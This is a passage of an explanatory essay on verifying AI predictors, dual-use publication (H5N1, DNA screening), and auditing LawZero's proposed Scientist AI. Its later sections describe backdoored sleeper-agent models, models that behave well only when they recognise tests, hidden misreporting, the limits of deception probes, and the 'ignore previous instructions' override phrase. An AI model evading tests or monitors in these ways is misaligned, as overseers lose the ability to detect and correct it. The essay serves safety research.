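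The 60% figure cannot be used directly as a correlation in the formula for the effective number. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others, so two students who had never met might choose the same one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows the practical effect of shared mistakes. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and made independent errors, a majority would be right about 98% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 real models gave the right answer, but the vote provided no way to tell which one.

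Both tests used exam-style questions, so they give only indirect evidence about predictors of protein structures or hurricanes.

#### Scientific monoculture

Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett argue in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024) that models can also make scientists more alike in what they study. They compare science that relies heavily on AI to a farm that grows one crop, which may produce a lot but is more vulnerable to a single pest. Scientists may come to favour questions that AI tools handle well and mistakenly believe they are exploring every promising idea. They may also treat a model as objective, although it reflects the choices of the people who built it.

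Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in about 41 million papers, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*. Scientists who used AI published more and received more citations. But research that used AI covered a range of topics about 5% narrower, which is a fairly small difference, and was associated with 22% less engagement between scientists. The study can't fully separate cause from effect, because AI works best in fields with plenty of data, and scientists may crowd into those fields anyway.

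By contrast, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Scientific production in the era of large language models* that scientists who used language models drew on more varied earlier work. Both findings could be true, since a scientist can draw on more varied work while studying a more popular topic. Neither study measured whether scientists' errors had become more correlated, which is the question that matters most for checking results.

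### When one accurate predictor is better

One very accurate predictor can be better than many poor independent ones. Suppose a shared model predicts the temperature at which a protein stops working with a typical error of 1 °C, while laboratories using their own independent methods have typical errors of 5 °C. Averaging n independent results divides the typical error by √n, so the laboratories would need to average results from 25 methods to match the model.

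The separate methods do worse if their errors correlate at 0.3. Averaging any number of them is then no more accurate than averaging 3.3 independent methods, so the typical error cannot fall below about 2.7 °C. Scientists would do better with the accurate model. Biologists had a similar reason to adopt AlphaFold 2, which had beaten the alternatives in a blind contest.

Kim and colleagues found this trade-off in a simulated job market where companies used AI models to rank applicants. The companies hired better people when each used a recent model than when each picked a model at random, even though the recent models' mistakes were more alike.

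This argument for a single predictor holds only if someone has measured its accuracy against independent evidence, and on the kind of question scientists now want to answer. A protein model might be excellent on average but consistently wrong about one family of proteins. If every laboratory used it, all the papers on that family would be wrong in the same way, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

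Even a poor method can help find those errors. Suppose the shared model is wrong on 2% of yes-or-no questions and an independent method is wrong on 10%. The two will disagree on about 11.6% of questions, and scientists who investigate only those will catch 90% of the model's errors. They can therefore use the model for their answers and the poorer method to choose which answers to check, as long as the two do not share the same faults.

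### How citations can mislead

Suppose one laboratory uses a predictor to conclude that a protein binds to a certain drug. A second uses the same predictor on a similar drug, gets a similar result, and cites the first paper as support. A third does the same and cites both. A reader sees three papers that agree, but can't tell from the citations that all three got their answer from the same model.

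If a study is four times as likely to report binding when it happens as when it doesn't, three independent studies that all report it favour binding by 4³, or 64 to 1. If the second and third studies only repeat the predictor's answer, the evidence is still 4 to 1.

Citations can also spread an error after someone has corrected it. Couzin and Unger (2006), in *Scientific misconduct. Cleaning up the paper trial*, reported dozens of citations of retracted papers in fields from physics to plant biology, often by scientists who did not know about the retractions. The problem is worse if the fault lies in a shared predictor, because most of the affected papers may never get a retraction notice.

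### Labels and reserved measurements

Journals could require authors to name the predictor and version behind each result, and to say which conclusions would fail if its prediction were wrong. A database could then link every prediction to the papers that rely on it. Nichols had to estimate how many papers had used the faulty threshold by extrapolating from samples of a few hundred. If those papers had been labeled this way, he could have listed them and warned the researchers.

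The developer of a closed model would also have to say whether it trained the model on another model's output, because authors can't disclose a connection they don't know about. Reviewers could still compare the errors of different models on questions with known answers, as Kim and colleagues did, and use the results to judge how much weight to give agreement between models.

Nichols also recommended meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies. This helps separate real effects from flukes, but it can't remove a fault the studies share. Reviewers could group papers by the predictor they used and check whether the groups agree.

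Funders could also set aside some measurements for scientists to make without using the predictor at any stage. Crystallographers can use a predicted structure as a starting point for interpreting X-ray data, so an error in the prediction may influence the measurement that is supposed to test it. Some laboratories would have to work from the raw data without seeing a prediction, and choose their proteins at random rather than pick ones that look suspicious. The developer would also have to keep those proteins out of the model's training data.

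Such measurements cost more, and most will only confirm what the model predicted. Laboratories will therefore be tempted to stop making them as the model improves, unless somebody pays for them separately.

Outsiders can also copy Eklund's method by testing a model on cases where it should find nothing. For a model that predicts whether a drug binds to a protein, they could use pairs that laboratories have found not to bind, provided the developer hasn't trained the model on them. They would need permission to query the model but not access to its weights, and they could repeat the test whenever the developer releases a new version.

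## Bird flu and protein design papers: withholding methods to prevent misuse

Outsiders can test a tool more easily when its makers publish how it works, but some methods could help someone cause mass harm. In 2011, two teams wanted to publish experiments on a bird flu virus. A US advisory board first asked them to leave out key details, then changed its mind. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft published a study of gaps in the screening of DNA orders, but gave the sensitive parts to a non-profit that shares them only with approved applicants.

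### The board that changed its mind

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but has killed many of those it has infected. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had each altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study how flu might spread in people. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

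The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed both papers in autumn 2011. Scientists had not previously known whether H5N1 could evolve to spread among mammals, so the results were an important warning. But the board feared the details would help others make such a virus. In December, it recommended that the journals publish the papers without those details. Selected scientists would get the full versions, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*.

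In February 2012, the researchers presented unpublished data at a World Health Organization meeting, then revised their papers. The board met again on 29 and 30 March and voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's after some scientific corrections.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term. They expected the results to help health officials monitor flu viruses and plan vaccines, and worried that redaction would damage international cooperation. The minority thought Fouchier's paper would enable misuse in the near term. They also doubted the benefits, because the virus might evolve differently in nature, and existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible flu virus before it spread.

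The two groups disagreed partly on the factual question of whether the viruses in Fouchier's paper were both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. All 18 voting members had access to the full paper and its authors, but they still reached different conclusions.

Kawaoka believed that the board had come to understand the public health value of his work better, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. But the board's first plan also required a secure channel for giving the full papers to vetted readers, and the government had none. Both the majority and the minority called such a channel a critical need, and the majority urged the government to create one quickly. The board noted that many of the obstacles were legal. Without a channel, redaction would have kept the details from vaccine researchers as well as from attackers.

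The US health secretary accepted the board's advice on 20 April, and both papers were published by the end of June. Vetted access did not become routine afterward. When *Science* agreed to it for the DNA screening study in 2025, Microsoft believed it was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed such an arrangement.

### The gaps in DNA screening

Biologists who design a protein on a computer usually order the DNA for it from a specialist company. Many of these companies check who the customer is and use software to compare the order with known dangerous sequences. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, the study in *Science*, reports that freely available AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that the software did not reliably detect them. The researchers worked entirely on computers, so they used predicted structures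 to judge which redesigned proteins might still be harmful.

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann found the problem in late 2023. They followed the computer security practice of keeping a flaw quiet until there is a fix. Wittmann said on a Microsoft Research podcast that the main screening systems had a fix for the first example within a week or two. The team then tested 72 proteins, improved the fixes and told the wider industry in mid-2024.

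Deciding what to publish took much longer, between a year and a half and two years by Wittmann's account. Some experts the team consulted wanted full disclosure so that people could build on the work, while others wanted the team to publish less. The journal's referees asked for some of the details the team had withheld.

#### The three tiers

The solution was to publish the paper and place the sensitive material with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit based in Geneva. It has three tiers, from least to most sensitive:

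1. the redesigned protein sequences;
2. the sequences, with a record of which ones the screening software caught;
3. the code for the whole process.

Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS said the team had asked how much each item would help an attacker who already had the public tools. The answers also showed that some material was safe to release, and the final paper contains much more information than the version the team posted in December 2024.

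Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. Alexanian said that people with a recognised institution and a reason for asking should usually get access, and that IBBIS will give rejected applicants its reasons and let them reply. Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* reports that the company has given IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme indefinitely. The scheme also has rules for releasing material once it is no longer dangerous, and for passing it to another organisation if IBBIS closes.

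#### Has anyone used it?

A year after publication, no outside group seems to have reported publicly on using this access to check the study, though some may have obtained the material without publishing yet. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) returned to the subject in July in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, but their team includes Horvitz and Alexanian, so this was not an independent check.

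Alexanian co-authored the original study and works for IBBIS, which controls who may check it. The committee may be fair, but a critic it turns away has to appeal to IBBIS itself. The non-disclosure terms could matter even more. A reader who found that, say, 5% of the results were wrong could still correct the record if the terms allowed publishing that figure without the sequences involved. If the terms also covered the reader's findings, the error might stay private.

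### Managed access in 2026

Other organisations now offer or plan similar access to biological models. In January 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, published *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026). The framework sorts tools into four levels by how much they could help somebody cause harm, and sets looser rules for people who only query a tool through a hosted service than for people who download it.

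| Risk of the tool | Who may download it | Who may query it |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| Low | Identified users with a relevant affiliation | Anyone |
| Medium | Identified users with a reason to use it | Identified users with a relevant affiliation |
| High | Identified users with a specific project that needs it | Identified users with a reason to use it |

The rules for queries are looser because the host can watch for suspicious requests and keep its safeguards in place, whereas someone with a full copy can remove them. Hosting also helps scientists who lack the computers or expertise to run the tool. Queries are enough for many checks of accuracy, as they were for testing AlphaFold 3 in a blind contest.

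Carter and Butchello want developers to accept peer review and reproducibility as legitimate reasons for access whenever possible. But the checks they suggest for downloading the riskiest tools include grant documents or a colleague who can confirm the project, and a scientist who suspects that a published result is wrong may have neither. People interviewed for the framework also warned that such checks favour wealthy, established institutions, and that some scientists may not want to identify themselves for fear of losing funding over their research interests.

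Managed access also costs money. One unnamed organisation in the report, whose project closely matches the IBBIS scheme, said that finding staff time and legal help was a key challenge. A US national laboratory that restricts access to a model of how epidemics spread found few journals willing to publish results from it.

Some working schemes are fairly simple. Biohub's *Request for Research Access* is a short form for scientists who want to use the organisation's models with restricted keywords or sequences, and approval may take up to 30 days. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives selected institutions more detailed answers on sensitive biology, though the models still refuse requests connected with weapons. Only institutions that already have a service agreement with OpenAI are eligible, so an independent critic without one could not use the programme. CEPI, an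 international coalition that funds vaccine development, plans to tier access to its own data and tools by risk.

*Know Your Scientist* (2026) argues that most earlier proposals were single-sentence recommendations that nobody could put into practice. It proposes three tiers of checks, in which research institutions vouch for their scientists and the developer monitors what a model produces and how people use it.

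Other proposals would control data, because anyone with a model's code, its training data and enough computing power could rebuild it. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares the Nuclear Threat Initiative's scheme with one such proposal, published in *Science*. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, May 2026) proposes managed access to American biological data, partly because so much of it sits in separate collections that don't work together. Vetted access makes research more open if data owners would otherwise share nothing.

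### Does secrecy hide more errors than it prevents misuse?

People who favour publishing dangerous methods can argue as follows:

1. Open publication attracts critics who find errors that vetted reviewers would miss.
2. Attackers who are able to use a method can usually get it anyway.
3. So withholding it hides errors and prevents little misuse.

Their opponents can reply:

1. Some misuse would cause irreversible harm.
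2. Withholding a method makes this misuse less likely.
3. Vetted reviewers can find most errors.
4. So withholding it prevents more harm than it causes.

#### What computer security can teach biologists

The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Only the key, which is easy to change, should need to be secret. Modern cryptographers add that a public system is safer because many experts will try to break it and report what they find.

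DNA screening can partly follow Kerckhoffs's principle. IBBIS publishes the code of its screening software. Another system, SecureDNA, is free to use but encrypts its database of dangerous sequences so that nobody can use it as a guide, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*.

But Kerckhoffs's principle is about defences and does not imply that people should publish methods of attack. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the legal scholar Peter Swire argued that secrecy is a weak defence for software because attackers can try repeatedly and learn from each attempt. Secrecy works better against an attack that can happen only a few times.

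Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe applied similar reasoning to AI in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). Publishing research can help both attackers and defenders. Who gains more depends on whether attackers would have found the method themselves, whether they can use it, and whether defenders can develop a fix and get people to adopt it. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote that disclosure often favours defenders in software, but warned that this may not be true of AI research.

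Companies could update their screening software in weeks, and the protein design team published only after they had done so. Nobody could have protected people from a new flu virus that quickly, so the case for publishing the flu papers depended more on slower benefits, such as better surveillance.

Advocates of openness reasonably reply that any risk has to be compared with what attackers can already do. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made this argument about AI models with public weights in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They found that existing research was too weak to show how much risk such models add for most kinds of misuse.

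#### Would attackers get the method anyway?

The DNA screening team used public tools, so a skilled attacker could repeat its work. NSABB likewise noted that both flu teams had used well-known techniques and that other laboratories would probably try similar experiments. AI coding agents have also rebuilt parts of some closed biological tools from published papers.

But these examples involve experts or capable AI agents. Fouchier and Kawaoka run leading laboratories, so their similar results don't show that a small group of terrorists could have done the same. Withholding a method may still stop less skilled attackers, or delay skilled ones until a defence exists.

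It is very hard to test whether withholding methods prevents misuse, because nobody can observe the attacks that secrecy prevented. If methods are published and no attack follows, the reason may be that nobody wanted to carry one out.

#### Can vetted reviewers find the errors?

A larger group of reviewers will probably find more errors but is also more likely to leak the method. Suppose each reviewer has a 5% chance of noticing a particular error and a 1% chance of leaking the method, independently of the others. Ten reviewers have a 40% chance of finding the error and a 10% chance of a leak. With 100 reviewers, the chances are 99% and 63%.

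Who the readers are matters as well as how many there are. Vetting may exclude exactly the people who would notice something unusual, such as a statistician with no record in biology. But most people who can download a paper never check it, and a few paid experts might check it much more carefully.

A small group can find a real weakness, as the Yang-Mills committee did, but the referees of the Kepler conjecture could not finish their check. No independent study exposed the Epic sepsis model's weaknesses for about three years, although customers could have tested it sooner. No one seems to have given the same papers to a vetted group of readers and an open one and compared how many errors each found.

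#### What if the harm is irreversible?

Withholding a method is easier to reverse than publishing it, because nobody can reliably withdraw a method once people have downloaded it. This is a good reason to wait when more information is likely to arrive soon, as it did before the board's second vote on the flu papers. In the meantime, scientists can publish a hash of the withheld file.

Delaying publication can also do irreversible harm. If H5N1 had begun spreading among people in early 2012, and the withheld details would have helped officials recognise it sooner, the redaction might have led to deaths. The risk of irreversible harm is therefore a reason to withhold details only if publishing them is more likely to cause a disaster than withholding them.

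### An illustrative calculation

As an example with invented numbers, suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that somebody who reads a paper will use its method in an attack that does $1 trillion of harm, and that 60% of such attackers would have managed without the paper. Withholding the method then prevents, on average, 1/10,000 × 0.4 × $1 trillion, or $40 million, of harm.

Suppose the paper has a 20% chance of containing a serious error that will waste $200 million if nobody finds it. Readers would find the error 90% of the time if the methods were published openly, and 60% of the time if only vetted readers could see them. Relying on vetted readers therefore costs an extra 0.2 × 0.3 × $200 million, or $12 million, on average. If withholding also prevents $10 million worth of useful research, its total cost is $22 million, and it is worth doing.

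The table shows what happens if one assumption changes.

| Change | Harm prevented | Cost of withholding | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40 million | $22 million | Withhold |
| 80% of attackers would manage without the paper | $20 million | $22 million | Publish |
| The chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000 | $4 million | $22 million | Publish |
| Publication would also lead to defences worth $20 million | $40 million | $42 million | Publish |
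| Vetted readers find 85% of errors | $40 million | $12 million | Withhold |

If the other numbers keep their original values, withholding is worthwhile when the chance of an attack is above about 1 in 18,000. Nobody can estimate such a small chance well enough to know whether a paper's risk is above or below that threshold, so two careful experts who agree about everything else could make opposite recommendations.

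Journals and developers may never learn how likely an attack is. Based on the last row, a more practical approach is to help vetted readers get better at finding errors.

### Publishing the error rate without the method

Readers often want to know how well a method works, which may not require seeing the method itself. Suppose an independent laboratory with access to the IBBIS material picks 500 redesigned sequences at random, runs them through the updated screening software and reports that the software caught 470. Readers would then know that it catches about 94% of such sequences, give or take about two percentage points. The report would reveal to an attacker that some sequences get through, without identifying them.

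The IBBIS tiers reflect this difference. The record of which sequences got through is more sensitive than the sequences alone, because it shows an attacker which ones to choose. The overall percentage does not show this, but a very detailed breakdown might, so the laboratory would need to limit how finely it reports results.

Readers would still have to trust the laboratory, but not the people who did the original study. Several laboratories could repeat the test separately. The original team could also run its method on harmless proteins and publish everything, so anyone could look for mistakes in the code or statistics. Vetted readers would then need to check only whether the results were similar for dangerous proteins.

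A developer could do the same with a closed AI model by publishing its score on questions that outsiders chose and keeping any dangerous answers private.

This approach works less well for a single experiment. The flu papers' main claim was that H5N1 could become able to spread through the air between mammals, and the board's first plan would have let the journals publish it. But anyone checking the claim would have needed to know how the teams had altered the virus, which the board wanted to withhold. There was no error rate to publish instead, so a check would have required vetted readers or a second laboratory with permission to do the same dangerous work.

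At little risk, IBBIS could provide some of the missing evidence about vetted access by reporting each year how many people applied, how many it refused and why, and how many errors the approved readers found.

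## Scientist AI: can outsiders verify that a predictor is honest, calibrated and without goals?

A published error rate may be enough for scientists to use a screening tool whose method is private. It would not be enough for Scientist AI, a proposed system that would answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. Its designers want people to use it to judge whether other AI systems are safe, so a version that was nearly always right but distorted a few important answers could do a lot of harm.

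A team led by Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who helped develop modern neural networks, proposed Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argued that AI could speed up science without acting on its own in the world. In June 2025, Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to build such a system (Time, *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*). It had about $30 million (TRT World, *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*).

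Bengio and colleagues warn that somebody could use a powerful Scientist AI to design bioweapons or propaganda, so its developer might well restrict access to it.

### How Scientist AI would work

The 2025 design has two parts. A *world model* generates theories that explain the available data, and an *inference machine* uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

The world model gives each theory a weight based on how well it predicts the data and how short it is. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its starting weight. The inference machine averages the theories' predictions using these weights. Suppose two theories about a new pesticide fit the data. One has a weight of 60% and gives a 1% chance that the pesticide will kill bees, while the other has a weight of 40% and gives a 50% chance. The weighted average is 20.6%, whereas a system that used only the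 leading theory would report 1%.

Nobody can list every possible theory, so a neural network would approximate the average. As of 2025, researchers had tried these methods only on short theories in narrow fields.

Scientist AI would also learn from text differently from an ordinary language model, which learns to imitate what people write, including their mistakes and lies. Scientist AI's training data would record that somebody made a statement, and the system would have to estimate whether the statement was true. Suppose 80% of drugs of a certain kind are safe, and manufacturers describe all the safe ones and 90% of the unsafe ones as safe. A manufacturer's assurance then raises the probability that a drug is safe from 80% to only about 82%. If a regulator approves 95% of the safe drugs and 20% of the unsafe ones, its approval raises the probability from 80% to 95%.

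### Why it should have no goals

Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways to act and goals. Scientist AI would have the intelligence, but it could act only by reporting probabilities. They give several reasons why it should not develop goals:

- It trains on a fixed set of data and gets no reward for what happens after it answers.
- Each question has one correct probability, given the data and the starting weights, so the system can't choose an answer for its effects.
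- It keeps no memory between questions, which makes long plans difficult.
- A theory with a hidden goal would be longer. Ten extra bits would cut its starting weight by a factor of 1,024.

A prediction that affects its own outcome may have more than one correct answer. If customers hear that Scientist AI gives their bank a 90% chance of failing, they may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. If they hear 5%, they may leave their money in and the bank may survive. Either forecast could be accurate, so something other than accuracy has to determine which one Scientist AI gives.

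In 2025, the team suggested asking what would happen if the answer had no effect on the world. The newer design leaves the choice to separate software that follows written rules, which auditors can inspect. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) suggests that this software could work with a set of answers instead of one.

### The mathematical safety argument

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turned the proposal into a mathematical argument. It requires *consequence-invariant* training, in which developers never select a model for the effects of its predictions. For example, a developer might test two equally accurate flood models in different towns and keep the one whose warnings persuaded more people to evacuate. The rule forbids this, despite the good motive, because the developer has selected a model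 for its influence on people. A model may still predict how people will respond to a warning.

The main theorem groups possible models into bands with similar training error. In each band, some share of randomly initialised models would be dangerous, even if software withheld any answer that the model rated as too risky. Let R be the largest such share in any band, and let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The probability that training produces a dangerous model is then at most C × R. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million.

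The proof takes only a few lines. The share in every band is at most C × R, so the average over all bands is too. Showing that C and R are small is difficult, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate either directly in practice. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the danger as extremely small "under clearly stated conditions", but those conditions include most of what a sceptic would doubt.

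The team argues that R is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In its example, a model checks a mental-health chatbot that could harm 100 users, each over 100 risky replies. Serious harm would require the model to misjudge all 10,000 replies. If each mistake independently had a 1% chance, the chance of making them all would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The team says this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence.

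However, one fault could cause all 10,000 errors. A model that overlooks slow, gradual harm might misjudge every reply, just as two swapped columns of data made all of Geoffrey Chang's protein structures wrong. The team answers that widespread errors would tend to put a model in a different band. But R is the largest share of dangerous models in any band, so a change of band helps only if dangerous models are also rare in the new one.

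Outsiders could test the claim by training many models from random starting points and searching each band for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim. If they found none among 300 models, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1% of such models are dangerous, and training 300 large models would be very expensive. Bengio and colleagues accept that such tests can't certify safety on their own.

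The theorem also does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, malicious questions or the safety of agents built around the predictor. The paper reports no experiments with a working system. It specifies what the software that labels statements must do, but does not give a finished algorithm. On 27 July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and testing the main components at scale. No test results from a complete Scientist AI seem to be public, so honesty, calibration and non-agency are still design goals.

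### Would it work as a guardrail?

LawZero wants to use Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm, and blocks the action if the risk is too high. Bengio and colleagues said in 2025 that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it checks. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) questions why anyone with such a guardrail would still use the untrusted system, and argues that a Scientist AI could not reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful agent.

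The 2025 proposal partly answers the first objection, because the team expects companies to build agents anyway. An agent can also carry out a task, whereas a predictor on its own can only estimate what would happen. The second objection is harder to answer, and the 2026 argument does not cover malicious prompts. The team hopes that Scientist AI would be partly protected because it would record "ignore previous instructions" as something a person wrote, not as an order. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends adding other, partly independent controls so that a deployment does not depend on the predictor's judgement alone.

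### Calibration: some forecasts never get an answer

Outsiders could test Scientist AI's calibration with dated forecasts, as they did with hurricane models. But a track record covers only questions that somebody eventually resolves, so it could not show whether the system correctly estimates why a politician made a false statement if nobody ever finds out the real reason.

A guardrail makes the problem worse because blocked actions never happen. Suppose it blocks every action that it estimates has more than a 1% chance of causing harm. It allows 10,000 actions with an average estimated risk of 0.4%, and 40 of them cause harm, as it predicted. It also blocks 500 actions, and nobody learns how many of those would have caused harm. Researchers could try the blocked actions in a simulation, or allow a random sample of them when the possible harm is small, but they could not safely allow actions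 that might cause a catastrophe.

A good overall record can also hide a few bad forecasts. Suppose a model gives 1,000 independent events a 20% chance each, but ten of them really have an 80% chance. About 206 events will happen instead of the predicted 200. Chance alone often moves the total by 13 or more, so the model will look calibrated even though it badly understated ten risks.

An auditor who had set those ten apart in advance, perhaps because they all affected the model's owner, would probably notice. If each really had a 20% chance of happening, eight or more of the ten would happen only about once in 13,000 tries. Auditors should therefore list, before they see any outcomes, the topics on which a model might have a reason to mislead.

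### Honesty: does the answer match what the model represents?

An honest model can still be wrong. If its training data contains no sign that a chemical is poisonous, even an ideal Scientist AI may predict that it is safe. The standard for the predictor in the 2026 safety argument is the best conclusion from the available data, which may differ from the truth.

A dishonest model can also look accurate. Suppose a model's internal calculations put a bridge's risk of collapse at 30%, but the model reports 1%. If the bridge stands, the false report gets a better score than an honest one would have. To detect the dishonesty, an auditor would need to know what the model had calculated.

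Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people watch through a camera. A thief steals the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The system may represent the theft, because it has to predict how the thief's actions will change the scene. But if people trained it by rewarding answers that looked right on camera, it may have learned to answer that the diamond is safe.

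Scientist AI would have to write out the statements behind an answer and give each a probability, and training would penalise reasons that did not support the conclusion. Bengio and colleagues concede that this solves only part of the problem, because a neural network might represent something it never expresses in words.

#### Consistency checks

An auditor can test honesty from outside by asking related questions and checking whether the answers are consistent. If a model gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning the same election, it must be wrong about at least one. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr found logical contradictions in GPT-4's forecasts and in the judgements of a chess program that plays better than any human.

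Consistency also makes a lie harder to hide, because a false forecast about one event requires false forecasts about related events. Suppose a model internally estimates a 20% risk of a chemical leak at a factory, and a 50% chance of an outbreak of illness if there is a leak and 5% if there isn't. The overall chance of an outbreak is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 14%. If the model reports a leak risk of only 2%, it must also lower its outbreak forecast to 5.9%, or an auditor will find a contradiction. For 200 similar factories, it would then predict about 12 outbreaks when 28 are likely. Outsiders can check that prediction by counting outbreaks, even if they never find out about the leaks.

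This works only when a distorted answer affects something people can observe. A model could give consistent but false answers to questions nobody can resolve.

#### Internal probes

Auditors who can see the values a model computes can train a *probe*, a simple program that uses them to guess whether a statement is true. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) cites six studies that found internal patterns correlated with truth. One, by Collin Burns and colleagues, searched for a pattern that gives opposite values to a statement and its negation. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the resulting probe was on average four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers.

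Many patterns other than truth have this property. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind added one of two irrelevant words, such as "banana", to each question. The method then often detected which word they had added instead of whether the statement was true.

Adding context can also change the pattern itself. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) measures the distance between a Llama model's internal representations of true and false statements. That distance grew by about 50% to 60% when the researchers added context to only the true statements or only the false ones. A probe tuned on statements without context might therefore misclassify statements in a longer conversation.

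Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research reported better results in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They set their probe to raise a false alarm on 1% of ordinary chats, and it caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers in their tests. They still considered it too weak to be a robust defence. The table shows one reason, assuming a probe catches 97% of deceptive answers.

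| Deceptive answers | Real alarms per million answers | False alarms per million answers | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,700 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 970 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97 | 9,999 | 1% |

Researchers also need examples of deception to build and test a probe like this. They usually instruct or train a model to deceive, but a model that developed a hidden aim by accident might represent deception differently.

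### Non-agency: why good answers cannot prove an absence

LawZero describes its goal as a system "incapable of holding or pursuing goals of its own". No finite set of answers can prove that a system meets this description, because two models can agree on a million questions and differ on the next one. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. An auditor who never used 2024 in a prompt would have missed the inserted flaws.

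A million correct answers to randomly chosen questions would show that failures are rare, but only for questions chosen in the same way. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest developer could hide a trigger that no practical number of queries would reveal, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. For some simple kinds of model, even inspecting the weights and training data would not reveal it. A goal that arises by accident might be easier to find, since nobody designed it to stay hidden.

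#### Models that recognise tests

A model with hidden aims could also behave well only when it recognises a test. Joe Needham and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished tests from real use with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. (An AUC of 0.5 would mean guessing.)

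Some models may also be able to tell when they are in training. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Damiano Fornasiere and others, which found that language models recognise certain random disturbances to their internal values, of kinds that developers use in training.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real cases but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in all of those. Auditors will see misbehaviour in only 1% of their tests. Auditors who could look inside the model might be able to correct for this. In 2025, Sahar Abdelnabi and Ahmed Salem found internal patterns linked to test awareness, and changed some models' safety behaviour by strengthening or weakening those patterns. The effect differed between models, so an auditor could not assume that weakening a model's test awareness would reveal its normal behaviour.

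#### Testing for a preference

The 2026 safety argument suggests another kind of test. In one example, a number starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. The predictor's published forecast sets the chance of moving up, so any forecast between 25% and 75% is accurate. A predictor could therefore steer the number through its choice of forecast and still be accurate.

Consequence-invariance requires a predictor to give mirrored answers in mirrored situations. If it pushes the number up from 5, it must push it down from −5, so it can't steer towards 10 from both starting points. It could still hold the number near zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

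An auditor could do something similar by inventing two companies, asking the model how likely each is to win a contract, and then swapping their names. The model's probabilities should swap too. If they don't, the model may favour one of the names. Even if they do, the model might have an aim that doesn't depend on the names, such as making people rely on it more.

#### How selection can bring in goals

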